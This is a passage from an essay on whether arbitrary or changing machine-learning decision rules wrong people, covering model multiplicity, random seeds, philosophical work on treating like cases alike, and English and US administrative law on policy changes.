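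A rejected loan applicant has a stronger complaint if the lender's own training process could easily have produced a model that approves her. Self-consistency, which measures how often models from the same training process agree about a case, is therefore a better guide to the strength of her complaint than ambiguity, which measures how many cases get a different decision from at least one equally accurate model. If a lender's models disagree mainly about cases near the cut-off, as the rules that Singh and Castillo studied did, the lender could tell most rejected applicants that all its candidate models agreed, and tell the rest that their cases were close.

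People can have reasons both to resent disagreement between credit scores and to welcome it. In a study of 500,000 files, 29% of consumers had scores that differed by at least 50 points between the three American credit bureaus. The legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, whom Black and colleagues cite, took this as a sign that many of the scores were arbitrary. But the same variation may help someone with one bad score, because another lender may use a different bureau. Black and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the choice of model, but they assume that the bureaus have similar information and goals, which the 29% figure can't confirm.

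A rejected applicant may want the decision reversed as well as explained. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that conflicting predictions from equally well-supported models can be grounds for overturning the decision. They judge a decision by the decision-maker's own principles. If a lender has decided to approve anyone whose chance of repaying is above 60%, the facts in an applicant's file put her either above or below that line. If two models place her on different sides, at least one of them is wrong.

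This requires the lender only to follow a standard it has already adopted, not to be good at making money. If the lender never announced the standard, it is less clear that the standard gives the applicant a claim. The conflict also makes approval as doubtful as rejection. Unless the lender has a policy of favouring applicants in doubtful cases, that is a better reason to review the application again, perhaps by asking for another fact, than to grant the loan.

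### Coins, seeds and public benefits

The table applies both views to four cases. Neither paper discusses all of them, so some of the verdicts are inferences.

| Case | Creel and Hellman | Black and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A lender tosses a coin between two tied applicants | no wrong, because fairness can be a reason for a lottery | acceptable if the lender has a reason for using chance |
| A lender uses whatever model its random seed happened to produce | no wrong, because the model serves the lender's aims | objectionable, because nobody considered the choice |
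| A developer tries seeds until one produces a model that rejects a particular person | wrong if the motive is a bad one, such as racial prejudice | wrong, and the model's accuracy can hide the motive |
| A public body uses an unexamined seed to decide who gets benefits | outside the main argument, which concerns fields without set criteria | objectionable, because government has a special duty to be consistent |

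An applicant rejected by a coin toss and one rejected because of an unexamined random seed may have had the same chance of success, but the lender treats them differently afterwards. A lender that tossed a coin knows that the loser was as good a candidate as the winner, and can tell her so. A lender that never examined the effect of its model's seed takes the output at face value and tells her that she is too risky. If half of the equally good models would approve her, that is misleading, and may lead her to give up or accept a worse loan. She will also get the same answer if she reapplies with the same file, whereas a new coin toss would give her another chance. These are reasons to object to the unexamined seed even if nobody has a right to a non-arbitrary decision.

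The third case is easy to carry out. Suppose 20% of the models that a training process produces would reject a certain applicant. A developer who wants her rejected and trains ten models with different random seeds has an 89% chance of getting at least one that rejects her (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If the models are equally accurate, the one he picks serves the lender as well as any other, so his choice isn't arbitrary in Creel and Hellman's preferred sense. They can still condemn it as made for a bad reason, but their example is race, and they would need further argument to cover a personal grudge.

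Nobody could detect the manipulation from the model's accuracy, and the weights might not reveal it either, since an honest developer might have drawn the same seed by chance. The evidence would be in the record of the other nine runs, if the developer kept one. Creel and Hellman note that requiring rational decisions can help expose illegitimate motives, though they take no view on whether this works for algorithms. A rule that developers must fix the seed in advance, or record every model they train, could help expose such motives, so even someone who accepts Creel and Hellman's whole argument has a reason to support the rule.

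Public benefits differ from loans because the law usually defines who qualifies. A disabled person who meets the criteria is entitled to the money, so refusing her is wrong whether the cause was a coin flip, a random seed or a careless official. She also can't apply elsewhere, as a loan applicant often can. Two equally accurate models make the same total number of wrong refusals and wrong payments, so switching models wouldn't reduce the errors. But the agency can identify doubtful cases by looking at where the models disagree. If it could easily find and check those cases but doesn't, it has done less than it should for people with a right to a correct decision. Black and colleagues suggest that a government body use the majority vote of many models, which makes decisions depend less on any one training run.

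### Giving each person the most favourable answer

Another proposal is to give people the benefit of the doubt whenever equally good models disagree. Sokol, Kull and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-model Fairness*, call a model cross-model fair to a set of people if every equally accurate model in the same family gives each of them the same answer. Where the models conflict, a person could argue for whichever one treats her best. If 1 stands for approval and 0 for rejection, the rule that gives everyone the best available answer is:

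$$f^*(x) = \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}_\epsilon} f(x)$$

In this paper, $\mathcal{F}_\epsilon$ is the set of models in the family that reach accuracy level $\epsilon$. A person is approved if at least one model in this set approves them. Sokol and colleagues compare this rule to the presumption of innocence, under which a court must acquit if it lacks convincing evidence.

In the loan example, this means approving anyone with a job or savings. Compared with Rule A, the lender gains ten good customers and ten extra defaults, so accuracy is the same despite the cost of those defaults. The rule approves 70 people, so a lender with money for only 50 loans couldn't apply it.

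Sokol and colleagues tested the proposal on three datasets about credit and income, using results from more than 100,000 training runs that others had uploaded to OpenML, a public repository. Giving everyone the most favourable answer nearly always reduced accuracy, by up to about 15%. The exception was a German credit dataset in which 70% of the people belonged to the favourable class. Approving everyone in that dataset is 70% accurate, so the rule improved on models that were less accurate than that.

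The rule tends to approve more people who will default as the models become more flexible. If every applicant is approved by at least one of the equally accurate models, the rule approves everyone, including those who will default. Sokol and colleagues therefore recommend allowing only models that make sense for the task, for example by requiring that a higher income never lower an applicant's score. They also suggest letting rejected people, or an oversight body, look for an acceptable model that would have approved them. This would give the developer an incentive to narrow the set of acceptable models, but the challengers would probably need access to the developer's data.

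Giving the benefit of the doubt makes most sense where the decision-maker has to prove its case, as when the state wants to punish someone. It is harder to defend for scarce loans or jobs, because giving one person a place denies it to someone else with an equally good claim. It also means that one model's approval can outweigh a thousand rejections. Sokol and colleagues raise this problem themselves by comparing the models to a jury, and suggest looking at how many models favor each outcome and why.

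### How the public judges these choices

Black and colleagues prefer a deliberate lottery to a choice nobody considered, but an online survey of 358 American adults by Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, suggests that many people have the opposite preference. Each participant read about one of eight uses of AI, such as detecting tumours, choosing whom to audit for tax, or upgrading airline passengers, and rated its fairness. Participants then learned that a second model agreed with human experts just as often but sometimes disagreed with the first, and they rated the fairness again.

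The average rating barely changed, and the small difference could easily be due to chance. In a follow-up analysis, ratings of the system's outcomes fell by about 0.12 points on a seven-point scale, while ratings of whether it was appropriate to use the system rose by about 0.13. Meyer and colleagues had expected participants to see the system as less fair once they knew about the second model. The design may have hidden some of the effect, because before giving their first rating, participants had read a general explanation of how equally good models can make different mistakes and that such models are common.

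Participants had much clearer views about what to do when the models disagree. When offered pairs of options, they chose a human expert about 80% of the times it was available, and a random decision only 28% of the time. Random choice was significantly less popular than every alternative except giving the bad outcome to everyone the models disagreed about. Participants even preferred using the original model and ignoring the other one. Meyer and colleagues point out that there is little mathematical difference between those two options for someone judged only once. They suggest that people may see a fixed model as more predictable and accountable.

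Preferences also depended on the task, and participants favoured a human expert more when the stakes were high. When asked for their own ideas before seeing the options, many suggested a random choice for airline upgrades, while over 80% of those asked about tumours, preventive care plans or job probation mentioned a human.

The scenarios were hypothetical, and no participant learned that the choice of model would change a decision about them. Meyer and colleagues expect that learning this would lower the fairness ratings. The survey is better evidence of which procedures people would accept than of whether an arbitrary decision wrongs anyone. A lender that holds a lottery for good reasons should still expect complaints, and would do well to explain those reasons in advance.

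### Whether human inconsistency is an excuse

Participants who wanted a human expert to decide may have assumed that any expert would give much the same answer. Defenders of automated decisions often reply that human judges are inconsistent too, and the evidence for this is strong. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), the legal scholars Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag analysed several hundred thousand US asylum decisions. At the immigration court in Miami, Colombian applicants had a 5% chance of success with one judge and an 88% chance with another. Clerks generally assigned cases at random, so differences between the cases are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

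An ordinary classifier would remove this kind of luck, because it gives identical files the same answer whoever is on duty. Luck would still play a part in choosing the classifier, and that choice would affect every applicant for as long as the agency used it. If equally accurate models disagree about far fewer people than human judges do, switching to a model may well leave fewer people's outcomes to chance. That is a good reason to use the model, but it doesn't justify ignoring the disagreement that remains, especially where the agency could find the contested cases by training a few more models.

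*When is automated decision making legitimate?* also objects to the comparison, because one person acting alone rarely makes hiring, lending or admissions decisions. Institutions make them, and institutions have rules, written reasons and appeals because individuals are inconsistent. The chapter therefore argues that a model should be compared with an institution that has these protections, not with a single unsupervised judge. Solon Barocas is an author of both this chapter and *Model Multiplicity*, so the two aren't independent views.

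Replacing officials with software can weaken those protections while making decisions more consistent. The chapter describes an automated system for deciding whether ill people should get a state-funded caregiver. On the system's form, an assessor recorded that one person had no foot problems, because that person was an amputee. The system would treat every amputee with that answer alike, but someone who could look beyond the form would have seen that the answer made no sense.

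## Treating like cases alike

Formal justice requires only that like cases be treated alike, so a bad rule can satisfy it as easily as a good one. The caregiver software met this requirement even though it assessed amputees badly.

Formal justice seems to offer a rejected loan applicant a simpler complaint than arbitrariness does. She only has to show that the lender gave a different answer to someone like her, not that it owed her a loan or even a good reason for refusing one. But she has to explain what makes the two of them alike, and the other person has to be a real applicant, so it isn't enough to show that a different model would have approved her.

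### The charge that the principle is empty

The legal scholar Peter Westen argued in *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982) that the principle of treating like cases alike has no content of its own. To apply it, we need a standard for deciding which people count as alike, and once we have that standard, we already know how to treat each of them. Suppose the law gives a benefit to anyone who earns less than £15,000 a year, and an agency pays one person who earns £12,000 but refuses another who earns the same. The second person can complain that the agency treated like cases differently, but her income already entitles her to the benefit, so the comparison adds nothing. Westen also thought that talk of equality led people into errors, and he wanted lawyers to give it up.

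Schauer also argues, in *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, that any two things share some properties and differ in others. Decision-makers who treat two cases alike are therefore choosing which differences to ignore, not discovering that the cases are alike. In a pass/fail course, the best student gets the same grade as one who barely passed. A loan threshold of 60% likewise puts applicants with scores of 61% and 95% in the same category.

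Creel and Hellman use Westen's criticism to reject formal justice as a separate complaint against algorithms. The complaint might be that a lender applies its rule to some people and not to others. A fixed model avoids this fault because it applies the same rule to everyone. Binns (2020) notes in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* that models generally give identical inputs identical outputs until a new version replaces them. Or the complaint might be about the rule itself. Creel and Hellman imagine a short woman and a tall man who are equally good at making widgets. They are alike for a company hiring widget makers, but not for someone picking a men's basketball team. If the company's algorithm selects her and rejects him, the company has missed a good worker. His complaint is then that the company could have served its own aims better, and Creel and Hellman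 have already argued that this doesn't wrong him.

Their reply works for the widget company but not for the lender with money for fifty loans. Half of the people with a job and no savings repaid, and so did half of those with savings and no job, so a lender that cares only about repayment has to regard the two groups as alike. Rule A approves the first group and rejects the second, but switching to Rule B wouldn't help the lender because it makes the same number of mistakes. A lender can therefore treat similar people differently without being inefficient, and whether this is unfair remains open.

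### When reasons run out

Marmor (2004), in *Should Like Cases Be Treated Alike?*, thinks the principle of treating like cases alike matters only where reasons leave more than one decision open. If good reasons settle two similar cases, judges who follow those reasons will decide the cases similarly even without the principle.

His main example is a sentence for armed robbery. Suppose anything from 8 to 12 years would be a proportionate punishment, and no reason favours one figure over another. One court gives a robber 10 years. Another robber, whose case is the same in every relevant respect, gets 12. The second robber can't object that 12 years is too long, only that it is unfair when the first got 10. Nor can he show that either court made a mistake, since both sentences were proportionate.

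Reasons may also fail to settle a case when a court has to choose between values it can't rank, such as economic efficiency and environmental protection. The same can happen when a court has to apply a vague word to a borderline case, such as deciding whether a teacher who slightly exaggerates a struggling pupil's achievements is "dishonest". Both problems arise for language models when their written principles conflict or use words such as "objective".

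Marmor finds two limited grounds for uniformity in such cases. One is that people should be able to see that a court is impartial. The robber who gets 12 years may suspect prejudice, and a rule that later courts follow earlier sentences would reassure him. Marmor considers this a weak argument, because published reasons and appeals can give the same reassurance without taking away the judge's discretion. A prejudiced judge could also get around the rule by finding some difference between the cases. This last objection is weaker when a fixed model makes the decision, because the model can't add a new distinction for one defendant.

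The other ground is that people may have relied on earlier decisions. Marmor points out that this reasoning is partly circular, because it is only reasonable to expect courts to repeat their decisions if they have a practice of doing so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* gives the example of a supplier who sells stationery to a company in January and may hope for another order later in the year, but isn't entitled to one. We can still argue that courts should become more predictable. Marmor finds this convincing for taxes, since people need to work out what their business plans will cost, but not for punishment. He thinks nobody benefits from letting robbers work out their sentence in advance, as long as every possible sentence is proportionate. Credit is probably closer to tax, because people save and pay off debts to qualify.

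Uniformity also has drawbacks. The effects of a ruling may take years to appear, and courts that decide similar cases differently can learn which approach works better, provided that someone monitors the results. Different populations may also reasonably prefer different options. An academic's life may be neither better nor worse than a merchant banker's, but people may still prefer one to the other. Marmor concludes that treating like cases alike is not necessarily desirable, and that whether courts should do so has no conclusive answer.

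Others give equality more weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who innocently buys stolen goods. Her claim to them may be just as good as the original owner's, so a legal system can reasonably favour either. But according to the entry, once a court has chosen, equality is a reason for later courts to make the same choice.

The criminal law scholar Dan Markel argued that unguided sentencing is unconstitutional in the United States. According to Hessick (2025), in *Equality and Justice*, Markel distinguished discriminatory decisions (such as those based on race) from arbitrary ones (such as those based on a defendant's name) and random ones (such as those made by a coin flip). He thought all of them conflicted with equal treatment, and he wanted guidelines to constrain judges. Hessick objects that rules written in advance always omit some facts that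 matter to a just sentence. They may cover guns and the amount stolen, but the next case will depend on something else. A state that wants equal sentences therefore has to accept some that don't fit the crime.

The same trade-off affects models, which can treat people alike based only on the facts in their files. Binns notes that someone who believes each person deserves individual assessment could call even a perfectly consistent model unjust, because it generalises across everyone with the same recorded features.

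### Two innocent men and two deductions

In 1978, someone murdered thirteen-year-old Carl Bridgewater during a burglary at an English farm. Jim Robinson and Vincent Hickey received life sentences for the crime. They were still in prison eighteen years later, when it emerged that the police had fabricated the evidence. Both men were entitled to compensation, and the law required an independent assessor to take their other convictions into account. Robinson's assessor, Sir David Calcutt, deducted 10% for his long criminal record. Hickey's assessor, Lord Brennan, deducted 25%, although Hickey's record was neither longer nor worse than Robinson's.

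Hickey challenged the larger deduction and lost. The first judge accepted that a single assessor would not have treated the two men so differently, but held that each deduction was reasonable on its own. The House of Lords agreed that Lord Brennan did not have to follow the earlier decision. Lord Bingham thought Lord Brennan was not even entitled to follow it if he believed it was wrong.

Perry (2023), in *Consistency in Administrative Law*, argues that Lord Brennan should have deducted 10%. He first distinguishes inconsistency at one time from inconsistency over time. An official who decides two like cases differently on the same day normally holds contradictory beliefs about what such cases deserve, which many philosophers consider irrational. But someone who believed yesterday that Johannesburg was the capital of South Africa, and has since learned that it isn't, has done nothing irrational.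 So if inconsistency over time is wrong, it must be wrong for some other reason.

Perry considers whether fairness gives officials a reason to follow their earlier decisions. On the strong fairness principle, an official who has treated one case in a certain way has a decisive reason to treat later like cases the same way. Perry rejects this because it would force officials to repeat their mistakes. A more moderate principle would make the earlier decision one reason among others, which a better reason could outweigh. Perry rejects this too, because the courts' imprisonment of Robinson, who was innocent, was no reason at all to imprison Hickey, who was equally innocent.

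He accepts only the weak fairness principle, which gives officials a reason to repeat an earlier decision if that decision was correct. To show that fairness requires at least this much, he imagines two people with identical visa applications, both of which an immigration officer should reject. The officer rejects one and grants the other. The rejected applicant got the correct decision, but she can still complain that the officer treated someone with an identical application better.

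Perry's main argument is that the weak principle helps precisely when an official doesn't know whether the earlier decision was correct, even though it may seem useless then. Suppose exactly one of two possible decisions is correct, and the earlier and later officials disagree about which.

| | Earlier official was right | Earlier official was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Later official follows | correct and fair | incorrect |
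| Later official departs | incorrect and unfair | correct |

Fairness doesn't appear in the right-hand column because the weak principle doesn't apply when the earlier decision was a mistake. If the two officials are equally likely to be right, following the earlier decision and departing from it have the same chance of being correct. But a correct decision that follows the earlier one is also fair, so following is the better choice. Perry compares this to choosing between two pinball machines with the same odds, one of which awards an extra free turn. He concludes that an official should decide a case as an earlier official decided a like case, unless the later official is more likely to be right. Calcutt and Brennan were both distinguished barristers with the same kind of evidence, and Perry sees no sign that either was the better judge of compensation.

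The weak principle only ever recommends decisions that are correct anyway, so one objection is that it is redundant. It is redundant for an official who knows which decision is correct, but for one who doesn't, it changes which choice has the better expected result, as the extra free turn does. It also matters when several decisions would be correct, as with the robbery sentences. If 10 years was a correct sentence for the first robber, the weak principle favours 10 years for the second, even though 12 would be correct too. Marmor gives the second robber's complaint much less weight.

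Another objection is that judges can't tell which of two officials is more likely to be right. Perry replies that judges already compare the ability and evidence of rival expert witnesses. Where they have no basis for comparison, he would have them treat the officials as equally reliable. A claimant would then only have to prove that the government had treated a like case better, and the government would have to show that the later official was more likely to be right. Foran (2022), in *The cornerstone of our law*, opposes making consistency a separate ground for challenging official decisions, because this could blur the difference between reviewing a decision and hearing an appeal. He would have judges consider consistency when they ask whether a decision was reasonable.

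Perry's calculation also leaves out how mistakes are spread. Suppose a hundred people have identical claims, and each official has an even chance of deciding such a claim correctly. If everyone follows the first official, all hundred decisions will be right or all hundred will be wrong. If each official decides independently, about fifty will be right. The expected number of correct decisions is the same either way, so Perry's argument supports following the first official. But disagreement among officials could alert someone to a problem that a hundred matching decisions would hide, which is close to Marmor's point about experiment.

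### How much the principle would demand

In *Should Like Cases be Decided Alike?*, Johnson and Jordan (2025) formally state the principle that like cases should be decided alike, and prove that it entails both Aristotle's principle of proportionality and Ronald Dworkin's principle of integrity, which roughly requires the law to form a coherent whole. The principle therefore does require something by itself, contrary to what Westen thought. But they also find that it settles far more cases than its supporters would want, often in ways that most philosophers and legal theorists would reject. In an earlier draft (2018), Johnson called the principle "always either unhelpful or pernicious".

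Requiring a lender to treat like cases alike can force it to treat very different applicants the same way. Suppose it regards two applicants as alike if their savings differ by no more than £10 and they are otherwise identical. If it approves someone with £5,000, it must also approve someone with £4,990, then someone with £4,980, and after 500 steps someone with no savings. The lender can avoid this by counting only identical files as alike, but then the requirement will apply to very few people. It could also offer gradually worse terms as savings fall, though it still has to refuse at some point.

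Computer scientists use the term "individual fairness" for the requirement that a model give similar people similar decisions, and they measure similarity as a distance between people's relevant features. Binns reports that nobody has a clear way to set these distances, and that this has probably limited the measure's use in practice.

Perry's weak principle is less exposed to these problems. It applies only to cases with the same pattern of relevant facts, and only if the earlier decision was correct, and even then other reasons can outweigh it. His visa example is also a reply to Westen. Under the visa standard, the officer should have rejected both applications, so the rejected applicant can complain only that the officer treated the other applicant better.

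### Equal accuracy as a tie

Perry writes about officials, but his test applies fairly easily to models too. He holds that two decision-makers are generally equally likely to be right if they have the same evidence and the same ability to evaluate it. Two models trained on the same records with different random seeds fit this description well. If they are equally accurate, each is right in half of the yes-or-no cases where they disagree, so there is no better reason to follow one than the other. By Perry's reasoning, fairness gives a lender that has already used one of them a reason to keep using it.

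A lender that replaces its model with an equally accurate one therefore needs a justification other than accuracy. The new model may be cheaper to run or easier to explain, or the provider may have withdrawn the old one. These can be good enough reasons, because the reason against switching is modest. Creel and Hellman would deny that a private lender owes applicants such a justification at all.

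Under Perry's rule, the lender may switch to a more accurate model even if it reverses earlier decisions about people with identical files. However, the new model has to be more accurate for the kind of case in question. Suppose it makes fewer mistakes overall but more about self-employed applicants. A self-employed applicant whom the old model would have approved can then cite Perry's rule against the lender, because the old model was more reliable about people like her.

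Perry's reasoning could also support a stricter rule than the one he adopts. Let $q$ be the chance that the new model is right when the two disagree, $v$ the value of a correct decision, and $f$ the extra value of a correct decision that is also fair. Following the old model is then better if:

$$(1-q)(v+f) > qv$$

If the new model is right in 60% of disagreements, this holds when fairness is worth more than half as much as correctness. For the update from 90% to 91% accuracy with 19% churn, the new model is right in only 10 of every 19 disagreements, so fairness needs to be worth only more than a ninth as much. A small gain in accuracy that reverses many decisions is therefore a weak justification for treating like cases differently. But nobody knows how to compare $f$ with $v$, so a lender can't use the formula to decide when to update.

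### Five ways for models to disagree

Suppose Mina and Tom have identical files, each showing a steady job and no savings. Rule A would approve both, and Rule B would reject both.

| Case | What happens | Different treatment of like people? |
|---|---|---|
| An equally good model that the lender never uses | Rule B rejects Mina and Tom | not between Mina and Tom |
| Two models in use at once | one branch uses Rule A and approves Mina, another uses Rule B and rejects Tom | yes, at one time |
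| An update between two applicants | Rule A approves Mina in May, Rule B rejects Tom in July | yes, over time |
| One person reapplying after an update | Rule A approves Mina in May, Rule B rejects her in July | only between Mina's two applications |
| One model giving varying answers | a language model approves Mina and rejects Tom on the same day | in the result, but not in their chances |

If the lender never uses Rule A, Mina can't point to anyone who was approved under it. She can still ask why the lender chose Rule B, but the lender might not give her a reason even if it treats everyone with her file the same way. Most of the disagreement that ambiguity measures is like this, because researchers train the alternative models and nobody uses them on real applicants.

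Mina could perhaps compare herself with the applicants Rule B approves who have savings and no job, and who are just as likely to repay as she is. If likelihood of repayment is the only thing that makes applicants alike, then the lender is treating like people differently within a single model. Rule A helps her show this, since it swaps the two groups' outcomes and is just as accurate. But the lender can't approve everyone in both groups, because thirty of its fifty loans go to people with both a job and savings, which leaves twenty for forty equally promising applicants. The lender can still give those forty the same chance of a loan.

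A lender breaches formal justice most clearly when two of its branches use different rules at the same time. It then approves and rejects the same file on the same day, and it can't explain the difference by saying that it changed its mind. Yang found that a version other than the one requested had answered many batches of requests, which suggests that a company could run two models side by side without knowing it. If the lender is running a trial to see which rule works better, it can offer a defence similar to Marmor's case for experiment, especially if it assigns applicants at random and ends the trial once it has an answer. If the two rules belong to different lenders, no single decision-maker has treated Mina and Tom differently, and Tom can take his file to the lender that approved her.

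These problems don't arise for people who get the same prediction from every model. Singh and Castillo found that this was true of nearly 70% of inmates across the scoring rules they compared.

When an update falls between the two applications, Tom is in Hickey's position. Perry's argument supports him if the rules are equally accurate, but not if Rule B is better at judging people like him. Tom's complaint also fails if something relevant has changed since May, such as a rise in unemployment that makes people with his file less likely to repay, because his case is then no longer like Mina's.

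Computer scientists have proposed rules for this situation that, unlike Perry's, favour the applicant. *Individual Fairness in Hindsight* (2018) requires that decisions about similar people never become less favourable over time. *Algorithmic Challenges in Ensuring Fairness at the Time of Decision* (2021) compares each person with everyone who received a decision at the same time or earlier. Under its definition, employees can check past salaries and see that nobody like them was paid more. The definition excludes future decisions because full consistency over time would often prevent any change.

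The difference shows if the lender updates in the other direction, rejecting Mina in May and approving Tom in July. Both definitions allow this, since Mina's rejection was fair compared with the decisions made up to May. Under Perry's argument, if the rules are tied, the lender has a reason to reject Tom as well, harsh as that seems. Approving him would be unfair to Mina if her rejection was correct, just as granting the second visa was unfair to the first applicant.

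Rules that allow only improvements can also become impossible to follow. After switching from Rule A to Rule B, the lender would have to approve everyone either rule approves, which is 70 out of 100 people. If a model approved someone by mistake, the lender would have to keep approving everyone like that person.

Mina's reapplication is the hardest case to classify. Her two applications are like cases by Perry's definition, because the relevant facts are the same, and his tie argument applies to them. But the visa decision seemed unfair because it favoured one person over another, and the lender hasn't favoured anyone over Mina. In July, it rejects everyone whose file matches hers. She has a complaint of formal justice only if she compares herself with someone else, such as a person with the same file who got a loan in May.

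Mina may feel the reversal more keenly than Tom feels his rejection. *Loss-Aversively Fair Classification* (2021) proposes judging updates by whether people do worse than under the old system, because people tend to measure a new system against what they already had. This explains why Mina is upset, but it doesn't show that the lender wronged her. To show that, she would do better to argue that she relied on the old rule and reasonably expected it to stay the same. If the lender told her in May that the approval would hold until August and she put down a deposit on a flat, she has a serious complaint, and it would be just as serious if the lender had never had another applicant.

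In the last case, a language model approves applicants with Mina's file in 60% of runs, so Mina and Tom had the same chance and one of them was unlucky. Markel would count this as unequal treatment, because he objected to random decisions as well as discriminatory ones. Creel and Hellman would accept it if the lender thought a lottery was fair. Their defence is reasonable for tied applicants competing for scarce loans, but only if each gets the same number of draws. Someone who submits the same file three times has a 94% chance of at least one approval (1 − 0.4³).

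Arbitrary differences cannot be defended as a lottery when the facts determine the correct decision. If a benefits agency used the same model for people who clearly qualify, it would wrongly refuse 40% of them. Under the weak fairness principle, it would also treat them unfairly, because it correctly paid others with identical claims.

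## What the law requires when a decision rule is arbitrary or changes

Suppose a government agency gives grants for job retraining. A model predicts from each application whether the person will finish the course, and the agency funds those predicted to finish. The agency then switches to a new model that is just as accurate. The new model rejects some people whom the old one approved last year, although nothing relevant in their files has changed.

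Courts in England and the United States have long had rules for public bodies that change their position. They developed those rules for policies and promises, so applying them to models takes some guesswork. The rules mostly don't apply to private companies, and discrimination law is the main legal limit on their choice of model.

### English law protects promises more than equal treatment

Perry distinguishes between an official keeping a commitment, such as a promise or a policy, and an official deciding similar cases the same way. English courts enforce commitments under certain conditions, but they have generally refused to strike down a decision merely because an earlier, similar case had a more favourable outcome. Hickey lost his challenge over compensation for this reason.

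The leading case on equal treatment arose from an investigation into tobacco price-fixing. In 2008, Gallaher and several other companies settled with the Office of Fair Trading, admitting wrongdoing in return for lower penalties. The Office assured one of them, TM Retail, that it would benefit if any other company appealed successfully. Six companies did, and the Office repaid TM Retail's penalty. Gallaher, which, like TM Retail, had not appealed, asked for the same treatment, but the Office refused.

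The UK Supreme Court sided with the regulator in *R (Gallaher Group Ltd and others) v The Competition and Markets Authority* (2018). It held that domestic administrative law has no distinct principle of equal treatment, and that consistency is generally desirable but not an absolute rule. TM Retail said it had relied on the assurance, and it would have had a strong case for a late appeal if the Office had broken it. Gallaher had knowingly taken the risk that others would appeal and win. Lord Sumption thought the assurance was a mistake, and Lord Briggs said the authority, not the court, should decide whether to repeat a mistake for the sake of equal treatment.

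Lord Sumption made a point much like Westen's. In a passage quoted in Administrative Law Matters' *"Unfairness" in Administrative Law*, he said that requiring equal treatment unless there is a reason for a difference "begs the question" of which reasons are valid.

Inconsistency can still matter in court, but Goudie (2018) notes in *Administrative Law Principles* that the judgment treats it mainly as an aspect of rationality, and irrationality is hard to prove. An agency that adopted an equally accurate model because it was cheaper, or because the supplier had withdrawn the old one, would probably pass the test. Perry proposes that courts enforce his rule for like cases, which would help the rejected grant applicants, but the current law is *Gallaher*.

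They would have a stronger case if they could show that the agency had committed itself. The doctrine of legitimate expectations can hold a public body to a promise, and sometimes to an established practice. Its best-known case is *R v North and East Devon Health Authority ex p Coughlan* (1999), which the Legal Action Group summarises. A health authority moved Ms Coughlan, who was severely disabled, and seven other patients to a new facility, promising it would be their "home for life". When the authority later decided to close the facility, the Court of Appeal ruled for her because the authority had not shown that any public interest outweighed its promise.

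*Coughlan* describes three levels of protection. Sometimes a public body only has to consider its old policy before changing it, and the court checks that the decision was rational. If the body promised to consult people first, the court will make it do so unless there is an overriding reason not to. If the body promised an actual benefit, the court weighs the unfairness of breaking the promise against the reasons for the change.

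In *In the matter of an application by Geraldine Finucane for Judicial Review* (2019), the UK Supreme Court confirmed that an authority can abandon a clear and unambiguous undertaking only if it shows that doing so is fair. Ministers had promised a public inquiry into the murder of the solicitor Patrick Finucane if a judge recommended one. The judge did, but a later government chose a more limited review. The Court agreed that his widow had a legitimate expectation of an inquiry, but she lost that part of her case because it accepted that the government had changed its mind in good faith on genuine policy grounds. The Court also declared that there had still been no adequate investigation of the murder.

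A policy gives people less protection than a promise. The *Finucane* judgment quotes Lord Justice Sedley's view, from a 2008 case, that nobody can expect a policy to stay the same. People can expect officials to apply it fairly while it lasts, and not to change it in a way that unfairly frustrates their reliance on it. Even published guidance that people reasonably rely on may not protect them from a change. 11KBW, a set of barristers' chambers, reports a 2019 challenge by Turkish businesspeople in which the judge found that immigration guidance made a clear representation but still upheld the change.

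Most of the rejected grant applicants have a weaker case. The agency probably never told them how the old model worked, and unpublished weights can hardly count as a clear promise.

### American law requires agencies to explain a change

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, US courts can set aside a federal agency's action if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". Courts mostly review the agency's reasoning, so an agency can lose because it explained a reasonable decision badly. US courts are also more receptive than English courts to arguments that compare cases. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held in *Independent Petroleum Association v. Babbitt* (1996) that an agency must treat similar cases similarly unless it can give a legitimate reason not to.

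The Supreme Court set out the main rules for agencies that change policy in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), after the broadcasting regulator began to treat even a single swear word on air as a possible violation. An agency has to show that it knows it is changing its policy and give good reasons for the new one, but it doesn't have to prove that those reasons are better than the old ones. It has to give a more detailed explanation if the new policy contradicts its earlier factual findings, or if people have relied heavily on the old policy.

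*DHS v. Regents of the University of California* (2020) shows how an agency can fail this test. The Department of Homeland Security had ended a programme that protected about 700,000 people from deportation, all of whom had been brought to the country as children. The Court found the decision arbitrary and capricious, partly because the department had not considered how people had relied on the programme when they enrolled in degrees, started businesses or bought homes. The department could have concluded that other interests mattered more, but it had to weigh that reliance when it made the decision, and it couldn't justify the decision with reasons it thought of later.

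The agency in the grant example could first argue that it hasn't changed its policy. In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), companies selling flavoured e-cigarette liquids complained that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had changed its requirements after they applied. The Court asked whether the FDA had changed its policy, and then whether it had acknowledged the change and given good reasons. It found the refusals consistent enough with the FDA's earlier guidance on scientific evidence, so that part of the companies' case failed.

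The grant agency would argue that it has always funded people who are likely to finish their courses, and that the new model only estimates this differently. The applicants would reply that the old model was the policy in practice, since it determined who got paid. None of these cases involved a model, so it is an open question whether replacing the model changes the policy. The agency's argument seems stronger if it retrained the same kind of model on recent records, and weaker if the new model also considers different facts or uses a stricter threshold.

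If the switch counts as a change of policy, it isn't unlawful just because the two models are equally accurate. *Fox* lets an agency change course without proving that the new approach is better, whereas Perry would have the agency keep the old model when the two are tied. But the agency must have chosen the change deliberately. If its supplier replaced the model without telling it, the agency can't have weighed anyone's reliance on the old one, and could offer only after-the-fact reasons.

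Some scholars want the law to also consider how the model was made. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (Cooper, 2024) connects the randomness in machine learning with legal ideas of arbitrariness and due process. This is an argument about how judges should think about models, and the Supreme Court did not adopt it in any of the cases above.

### When someone follows the agency's advice

Reliance is easiest to see when a decision-maker tells people how to get a better result, which computer scientists call algorithmic recourse. A typical method searches for a small change to a rejected person's file that would switch the model's output from rejection to approval, and the decision-maker passes that change on as advice.

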